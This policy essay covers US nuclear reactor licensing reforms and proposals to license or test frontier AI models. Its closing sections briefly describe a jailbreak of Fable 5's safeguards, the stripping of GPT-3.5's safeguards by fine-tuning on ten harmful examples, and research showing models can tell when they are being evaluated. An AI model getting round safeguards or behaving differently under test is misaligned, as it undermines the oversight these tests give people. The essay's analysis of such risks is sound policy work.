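The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology and be optional for applicants. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 ordered lower fees and faster reviews for new designs, with deadlines for some licences. It also told the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

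In October 2025, the NRC began charging advanced reactor applicants $148 an hour for certain work instead of $318, according to Nuclear News' *NRC cuts fees by 50 percent for advanced reactor applicants* (2025). The 2026 rates are $154 and $337, according to ANS's *NRC news*. If the discount covered every hour of an average design certification, it would cut the fee from about $60 million to $28 million. The saving of about $33 million is less than 7% of what NuScale reportedly spent, so cheaper reviews can do little to lower the total cost unless companies also need less evidence or can produce it more cheaply.

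President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 limited reactor decisions to 18 months, ordered new rules and called for fixed caps on fees. The NRC adopted the caps in *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*, so applicants now know the most they could have to pay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports faster licensing, objected in *NIA Public Comments* that the caps would not make the NRC more efficient or accountable. A cap may also leave the agency short of money when a poor application needs a lot of extra work.

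Other changes soon followed. From May 2026, NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for the hearings that the law requires before some licences. The same month, the agency proposed separate rules for microreactors, some of which would fit on a lorry. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a further proposal, made in July, that ran to 553 pages.

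### What Part 53 changes

Part 53, the set of rules that NEIMA required, took effect on 29 April 2026, well before the deadline. Companies may still use Part 50 or Part 52. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the main differences.

Part 53 leaves out the general design criteria, Part 50's list of features and capabilities a reactor must have. The applicant instead analyses how its design could fail and proposes ways to prevent or contain each failure. It no longer needs exemptions from rules meant for another technology. For example, it can propose a "functional containment", a set of barriers that together hold in radioactive material. These might include heat-resistant coatings on each particle of fuel, so the reactor might not need the airtight shell of a conventional plant.

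A company can also match the number of operators to its design, load fuel at the factory and, with a justification, build closer to large populations. It must consider a broad range of hazards, but it does not have to do the separate study of aircraft strikes that forced Westinghouse to change its containment building. The NRC is removing the aircraft requirement from Part 50 as well.

The applicant must still show that, in the most serious accidents the plant's safety systems must be able to handle, a person at the edge of the exclusion zone would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. For other accidents, the applicant must estimate the overall risk by methods the NRC accepts, and include combinations of equipment failures, human mistakes and outside events such as earthquakes. It may not rely on any single feature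 or human action to control these accidents, however reliable it calculates that feature or action to be. This principle, called defence in depth, keeps some of the protection that prescriptive rules gave against mistaken estimates. The applicant must also support its claims with some combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience.

The flexibility makes designs harder to review. Reviewers can check a plant against a list of features fairly easily, but they need more expertise to judge whether a company has thought of every important way its own invention could fail. The FAA made a similar trade-off when it replaced detailed design rules for small aeroplanes with required results, although in that case it could accept standards that industry committees had already agreed.

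NRC officials told Nuclear News that they expected to approve designs under Part 53 in 18 months or less, and that applications might cost half as much or less. In a 2023 draft analysis, the NRC estimated that it and the industry would together save $53.6–68.2 million on a single applicant. Nobody has tested these predictions. By mid-November 2026 the NRC had received no applications under Part 53, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors.

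### TerraPower's permit

The best evidence of faster reviews comes from a reactor that used the older two-step licence. TerraPower plans to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. It applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the formal review began in May. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* reports that the NRC had scheduled 27 months for the review but finished it in 18. On 4 March 2026 the commissioners authorised the permit, the first in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by water (NRC, 2026).

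TerraPower's chief executive said the company had worked with NRC staff for more than four years to get the permit, much of it before the 18-month formal review began. Early meetings let a company and the staff settle difficult questions before the company files, and the staff recommended such meetings after the NuScale review. Comparing official review times can therefore make a new process look faster than it was for the company.

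The timing also makes it hard to say who deserves the credit. Congress had been pressing the NRC to move faster since 2019. Part 53 did not contribute, because it took effect only after the commissioners had authorised the permit. Executive Order 14300 came about a year into the review, so it could have sped up only the later stages.

TerraPower expects to complete the reactor in 2030 but still needs an operating licence to run it. Until it gets the licence, it carries some of the same risk as the power companies of the 1970s, since the NRC could require changes to a partly built plant. The federal government shares the financial risk. GAO reports that the Energy Department awarded the project $1.979 billion under a programme that pays up to half of a reactor's costs.

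### Tests by other departments

Executive Order 14300 also called for a quicker licensing route for reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War had already authorised and tested. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets a company cite such an authorisation as evidence that its reactor's safety features work. The company must show which NRC requirements the earlier authorisation satisfies and explain how any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions meet the NRC's rules. For example, a test reactor might run for a few months in a remote desert, while the commercial version would run for decades near a town.

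Accepting good test results from another department saves the company from paying for the same proof twice. But the order also says the NRC should look only at new risks, not those the other departments have addressed. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power, and Congress set up the NRC in the 1970s so that an agency promoting nuclear power would no longer judge its safety.

This worry became public in September 2025, when David Wright told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had said at a meeting in June, while Wright chaired the NRC, that the agency would "sort of rubber-stamp" the other departments' decisions. Wright said he had objected. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026) quotes a person familiar with the meeting who disputed this account and said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies carry out their reviews at the same time. Under the October rule,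 applicants must still meet NRC requirements, but reviewers could rubber-stamp another department's work if they feel unable to question it. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman, thought the test would be how the agency handled the first such designs.

### A smaller role for outside experts

Congress wrote the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law in 1957, after the AEC overrode its outside experts' reservations about the experimental reactor in Michigan. The committee reviews the staff's work and reports directly to the commissioners. By law, it advises them on reactor hazards and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

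In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule that limits its advisory committee to tasks the law requires and to "truly novel or noteworthy" safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. In July, Democrats in Congress had warned about a bill to limit the committee's reviews (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026).

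The committee will still review construction permits and operating licences for new plants. It will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85. Gayed calls these reviews a bottleneck, but the NRC estimates that dropping them saves only 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal. Even at the full hourly rate, that comes to little more than $50,000, so any larger benefit would have to come from avoiding delay.

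Under the new rule, the committee will also need the commissioners' approval to begin a general study of a safety problem. This may matter more than the renewals, because an outside committee that chooses its own subjects is more likely to notice a pattern, such as the valve failures that preceded Three Mile Island, than one that waits for a request.

### The dispute over independence

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if the NRC and the White House cannot agree on a rule. In June the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson, who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, called the dismissal illegal. By February 2026 the NRC had lost more than 10% of its staff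 in a year. About a third of those who left had accepted buyouts, and the others had resigned or lost their jobs.

Three NRC officials told Camacho that the agency made major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. Energy Department officials also sat on the board overseeing the rewrite of the NRC's rules. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, said politicians and the industry were influencing the regulator at the expense of public safety. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the review took place out of public view, so nobody outside could tell how much the White House had changed. In June 2026, critics said a new Supreme Court ruling could make the NRC a target (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

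The administration replied that regulation had "stifled" nuclear energy for decades and that the NRC's new leaders recognised nuclear energy's potential. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, agreed that the agency shared the administration's aim of faster licensing but denied that the agency was compromising safety. He told a conference that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026).

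Some reformers outside the government think both sides misunderstand independence. Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, argues that the NRC was never fully independent of politicians, because presidents choose its commissioners and Congress can change its policies. The commissioners have also sometimes used their freedom badly. After NEIMA passed, they took an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules proposed by the staff. Their own procedures allowed 18 to 60 days, and they met that deadline in only a fifth of these votes. Stein still wants to strongly protect the agency's internal checks, including the staff's freedom to make unwelcome recommendations and the advisory committee's separate reviews. The staff cuts and the November rule bear directly on those checks.

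Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports faster licensing but thought White House review was slowing it. The NRC's commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but the White House still had it the following February. Greenwald said the administration had arrived believing the NRC was the problem and had not realised that the agency's reviews were already getting faster.

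Most of this is political control rather than capture. The Energy Department's role also restores part of the conflict that made the AEC a poor regulator. According to Stein, the law allows only the commissioners to issue a reactor licence, and they must issue one if the reactor meets the requirements. A president therefore cannot simply order a licence or withhold one from a company out of favour. But that protection is weaker if commissioners expect to lose their jobs for voting against the president's wishes, and if the White House makes the final decision on the requirements.

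None of the critics Camacho quotes identifies an unsafe reactor that the NRC has approved under pressure. This is only limited reassurance, because the new designs have not yet operated and the public cannot see the White House reviews. The loss of staff is easier to assess. GAO found in 2023 that the NRC was struggling to hire and keep enough people to review advanced reactors, and did not know whether its recruitment incentives worked. The NRC then lost a tenth of its workforce just before adopting rules that require reviewers to use more judgment.

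Lyman calls the overhaul an experiment to test whether overregulation has kept nuclear power from growing. He expects cheap natural gas and a lack of finance to prove more important. NuScale's experience gives his view some support. The NRC certified the company's design in early 2023, but that November NuScale and a group of western utilities cancelled its planned first plant, after the expected price of the electricity had risen sharply.

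## Proposals to approve frontier AI models in the United States

No American agency has the power to refuse a licence to an AI model, as the NRC can for a reactor. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked senators to create one. That September Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law that would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent body with the power to audit them. Congress never passed such a law. The idea returned in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

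### An "FDA for AI", raised and dropped

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later said President Trump would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Out of Control interprets this as a quiet retreat.

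The best argument against Hassett's idea is that approval could take too long. Out of Control points out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. People also use the same model to read medical scans, detect fraud and find security flaws, so a delay would hold up many kinds of work at once.

Testing an AI model can take much less time than testing a drug. Much of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug is spent on discovery and on trials in patients, who may take months or years to respond, while testers can put thousands of questions to a model in a day. A review as long as a drug's would outlast the model, but a model that stays useful for a year would lose about 8% of its useful life to a 30-day review. That loss would grow if officials kept asking for more tests, as drug reviewers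 sometimes do.

Hassett's phrase, "proven safe", is also a stricter standard than the one the FDA applies to drugs. An agency might never approve a general-purpose model if it had to wait for such proof without a list of which dangers counted.

### The June executive order

White House officials had meanwhile drafted a voluntary scheme. They invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed version allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

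Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to those models and work with it to select trusted partners. The test did not cover biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

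Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore could not cite the voluntary scheme as authority for a compulsory one, but the clause did not rule out blocking models. They kept whatever powers other laws gave them, and used one of them ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with strong safeguards against misuse. A few days later, on 12 June, the company received an order from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. News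 Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter, adds that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

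Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said that its own staff, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a method that defeated all of them.

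An administration official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an Axios report that officials had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems. This is a serious argument for acting fast, because criminals with a capable hacking tool could do great damage before any hearing took place, and officials may know of weak systems that they cannot describe in public.

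It is harder to explain why they acted against only one company. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but received very different treatment. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Pete Hegseth, who had already removed Anthropic from the Pentagon, celebrated the order.

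Lutnick withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that he made no such exception for Fable 5. He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he did not elaborate on the promise. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by the next day, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

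The order's legal basis was doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay found that no single body of law squarely supported it. Export rules normally list controlled goods by category. The Biden administration had planned a category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Trump's export-control office cancelled that rule in May 2025. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), sent to Lutnick on 18 June, describes the order as "a significant new application" of his powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

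### A licence without a licensing law

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, concluded that it created "a de facto licensing regime". Four days after Lutnick's letter, Ball argued in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, that every frontier AI company now needed the government's "explicit green light", regardless of the order's text.

Ball imagines a country with no FDA, where officials invite drug companies to show them safety data. One company declines and sells a valuable drug. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without making clear what would get the ban lifted. The real FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in a statute. It has to explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball does not want an FDA for AI, but he thinks institutions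 with such procedures protect companies from politicians' impulses.

Strictly speaking, only Anthropic needed a licence, and only for 18 days. But OpenAI's behaviour supports Ball's view, because it delayed GPT-5.6 without being ordered to, reportedly at the White House's request. It may have done so because it had seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight.

The episode is also much better evidence of political control than Dwarkesh Patel's hypothetical model that criticised tariffs. Generalist officials took a few days to judge a technical question about a company the administration was already quarrelling with. Critics can fairly ask why anyone would give such officials more power over AI.

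Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval because it would invite capture, politicisation and retaliation against companies out of favour. But officials already had informal power to block models, and *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls this informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". Londoño wants Congress to set clear rules that apply only to significant risks. A regulator created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within its statute. The objection to licensing still has some force, because Congress could create a new power to block models and leave the old ones in place.

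### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. It feared that stricter rules would miss the important dangers if they were written before anyone knew what those dangers would look like. Amodei now thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate AI much as the FAA regulates aviation.

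A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

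Boeing's own employees made many of the findings in the certification of the 737 MAX. The proposal avoids this weakness by not allowing an AI developer's employees to certify their own model. However, it does not solve the problem of regulators lacking expertise. The FAA had too few specialists who understood MCAS, and most people who understand the newest AI models work for the companies that build them.

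Limiting the power to four risks partly answers Patel. A court could reject an official's claim that criticism of tariffs is a biological weapons risk, but "loss of control" is much vaguer and would give a hostile official more discretion. Amodei asks for measures against favouritism and arbitrary decisions but does not describe any. He also does not say whether a company could release a model while officials were still deciding. Congress settled that question for drugs in 1962 by ending automatic clearance.

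Anthropic, Amodei's company, would be subject to this law and might gain from it. The AEI's objection about the cost to start-ups applies to his plan as much as to Hassett's. The computing threshold would partly reduce this problem, because a company that builds products on someone else's model would need no approval, though one trying to train its first frontier model would. But Anthropic was also the first American developer whose model the government pulled from the market, and in its statement that evening it repeated its support for a power to block unsafe models. It complained that Lutnick had not followed a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

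In the same essay, Amodei asks for faster drug approval. He expects AI to produce more and better drugs, and fears they will overwhelm regulators who assume most candidates do not work. He wants the FDA and its European counterpart to decide now what they would require before accepting computer predictions in place of some animal tests, and artificial comparison groups in place of some trial patients. He also wants them to avoid "excessive skepticism" towards drugs that work very well.

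One can consistently want a new regulator for AI and a less cautious one for drugs, because a bad drug mostly harms people who take it, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon can harm people who have never used it. But Amodei argues that the FDA still relies on assumptions that current conditions no longer justify, and the same could happen to an AI regulator, probably much sooner. He reports that Anthropic has already had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, whose fixed requirements directed effort to minor risks and omitted larger ones. The problem would be harder to fix in a law, which Congress would have to amend, than in a policy that a company can rewrite itself.

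### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI asked for much less in the blueprint it published on 2 June 2026 than Altman did in 2023. Khan (2026) reproduces the text and comments on each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests models when developers volunteer them. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

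This design is meant to keep a single official from deciding what the public may use. Khan considers that aim legitimate but thinks the plan is weakest against the worst dangers, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse because models are permitted automatically if CAISI misses it, so testing offers the least protection when CAISI is busiest. American drug law had a similar rule until 1962. Khan would replace automatic permission with a short extension, or match CAISI's funding to its workload.

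Funding is a practical problem for any of these plans. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. If $100 million paid for testing 20 models a year, the government would spend $5 million per model. Taxpayers could easily afford that, and it would spare new developers one of the costs that the AEI worries about. Testing also requires agreed measures, and Khan points out that none exist for loss of control or for AI's progress at improving itself. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these measures with the companies whose models it would test. Whoever writes a test largely decides which models pass, so regulatory capture is likelier to happen this way than through lobbying over individual decisions.

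Khan also asks why OpenAI wants the government to build an industry of private assessors for other parts of the plan. The country has about five frontier developers, so officials could do that work themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only harm that a model contributes to by helping with certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or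 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

A developer's duties would increase with its size. Every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. Only a very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

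These tiers answer the charge of incumbent advantage better than anything in Amodei's essay, because the heaviest duty falls only on the richest companies. However, a developer must meet both conditions to count as very large, so one that had spent $30 billion but earned only $4 billion would avoid the IVO. The department could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it.

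The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass with a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, but fail with a 3% chance, which is an expected loss of $30 billion. This test addresses the complaint about an "invisible graveyard", since the verifier has to count what the public would lose by going without the model. But nobody can yet tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. AI testers have nothing like the records of equipment failures that nuclear engineers rely on.

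Each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Drug companies also pay the FDA, but they cannot choose a different regulator. The bill tries to prevent developers from choosing lenient IVOs by requiring IVOs to be independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be too dangerous, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, favours an industry-funded body. If there were only one such body, companies could not look for a more lenient one, but they would still have influence over it if they could withdraw their money.

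An IVO could not block a model's development, release or internal use. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend any of these activities. According to Sexton, the central gap is that nobody would have to decide, before a model reached the public, whether it should be released. The bill gives the secretary something like the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, but requires no prior approval like the type certificate for an aircraft design.

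### Limits on the power to block

The FRONTIER Act contains much of what Lutnick's June letter lacked. The secretary would first issue a provisional order identifying the dangerous conduct and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to disclose the evidence and show that it was adequate. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days unless the secretary made new ones. The developer could challenge the final order in federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

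The weak point is the provisional order, which could take effect at once if the secretary thought the danger too urgent for a warning. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day might wait 30 days for a decision, and the order could last up to seven days more. The total of 37 days is about twice as long as Anthropic's models were restricted, and it could reach 45 days if the developer delayed its request. During that time, courts could not suspend the order, but they could still hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

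*Out of Control* argues that people use AI models to produce speech, so making developers wait for approval resembles prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before publication. American courts rarely allow that. This constitutional objection is weaker against an order to disable a model's hacking abilities than against an order about the opinions it expresses. But in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that even a lawful system of advance approval needs prompt review by a judge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* adds that due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Letting a judge review provisional orders within days would address much of this criticism while reducing safety only slightly.

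The bill also tries to take away the older powers by making these orders the only way any official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. This is the strongest protection against political control in any of the proposals. The most likely way around it is to give a different reason for the restriction. Lutnick gave no reason in June, but a later secretary could cite ordinary concerns about foreign intelligence, and the developer would have to persuade a court that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

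The main differences between the June measures and the four proposals are as follows.

| Measure or proposal | Who tests | Who can block | Standard | Appeal | Power to limit the number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Classified cyber threshold, used only to decide which models are covered | Not needed | No |
| June export controls | No formal test | Commerce secretary | None stated | Private negotiation | No, but the secretary singled out one developer |
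| Amodei | Government agency or authorised private bodies | The government | No unacceptable risk in four areas | Not set out | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | CAISI reports on risks and safeguards | Not needed | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer, at a hearing and then in court | No |
| Sexton | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | The vetting body | Safe to release | Not set out, but any block must be temporary | No |

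None of these plans includes economic entry licensing. Only Amodei and Sexton propose approval regulation. Sexton wants every decision to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. None of the plans resolves how approval would apply to a model that its developer keeps updating.

### From August to December

The voluntary scheme took shape while Congress considered the bill. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a framework for reviewing models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. Incumbents can therefore gain an advantage without any licensing law, because companies that helped write the rules know how to prepare for a review and their smaller rivals have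 to guess.

In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, another voluntary document, which points towards self-regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Because the commitment is voluntary, a company can abandon it when a competitor gets ahead, and it does not take away the power that Lutnick used in June.

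Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026, and the binding rules came from the states. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, reports that the state has opened registration for the companies the law covers. The federal bill would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" like these on developers, but it does not make clear whether existing laws count as new. If they do, states would have to stop enforcing them as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish the federal safety plans. The IVO assessments would start later still, a year after the department licensed the first organisation able to carry them out.

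## What a licence would cover: a drug's use, an aircraft type or a general-purpose model

None of the federal plans for approving frontier models settles what happens when a developer changes a model that has already passed its tests. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors can deal with changes because each approval has defined limits. The FDA approves a drug for an indication, at stated doses. The FAA approves an aircraft design within operating limits, such as a maximum weight and speed. The NRC licenses a reactor at one site, up to a set power. A general-purpose model has no such limits, since people use the same one to plan holidays and to write software for banks.

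### Off-label use

Even drug approval does not confine a drug to its approved use. Doctors may prescribe it off-label, meaning for a disease or age group, or at a dose, that the FDA has not approved. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 was off-label. Almost three-quarters of that off-label use had little or no scientific support.

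Some off-label prescribing is good medicine, particularly for children and for rare cancers, where a company may have no reason to pay for another trial. It can also harm patients. In the 1990s doctors often prescribed two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, together, although the FDA had approved them only for separate use. In 1997 doctors reported damaged heart valves in 24 women who had taken both, and the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine within months.

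An AI regulator could also approve a model for a few purposes and tolerate other uses. But with drugs, other institutions limit the harm from off-label use. Companies generally may not advertise an unapproved use, and a patient needs a prescription from a doctor, who can be sued or lose the right to practise. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the equivalent institutions for AI are still at an early stage. In most cases, people use a model without going through anyone who has professional duties.

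### Products that customers can change

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation is workable for medicines because regulators can identify each product and the company behind it, measure the main risks, see what companies are developing and testing, and stop most people from evading the rules. Frontier AI met these conditions poorly in 2024, though Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and a more settled industry could improve the fit.

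A drug's active ingredient is the same for every patient, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. But a model's developer or customers can fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can also add scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task in steps. A report of harm from one version may then reveal little about another. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples.

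Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a capable model that can act on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has it. A regulator that tested each alone could approve both and miss the danger of combining them, much as the FDA's separate approvals of the two appetite suppressants did not cover taking them together.

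Regulators can easily identify the companies that build frontier models, but not those that adapt them. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may change the model's risks but lack the expertise, or the access to its inner workings, needed to test it properly. If the original developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable computers can alter a copy in private. The FDA can order a drug off the market and the FAA can ground an aircraft, but no regulator can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator would therefore have to judge what a skilled stranger could turn the model into before allowing its weights to be published.

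### Harms that testers have not imagined

Drug reviewers know where to look for most problems. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage and estimate its probability. With AI, according to Carpenter and Ezell, testers may be able to name a possible harm without being able to estimate its probability, or they may fail to think of the harm at all. Banks had the second problem before 2008. Their stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

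AI developers rely heavily on a similar method called red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about one in 3,300. If people made a million similar attempts a day, about 300 could succeed. This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that later attackers will behave like the testers, whereas real attackers share successful methods and invent new ones. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, but officials heard of a way round some of them within days of its release.

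Some dangers have become easier to test for because there are now recorded cases of them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. Testers can give a model a set of vulnerable programs and count how many it breaks into. They have no test as good for loss of control, where the event they most want to predict has not happened.

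### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike a pill, a model can often detect that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

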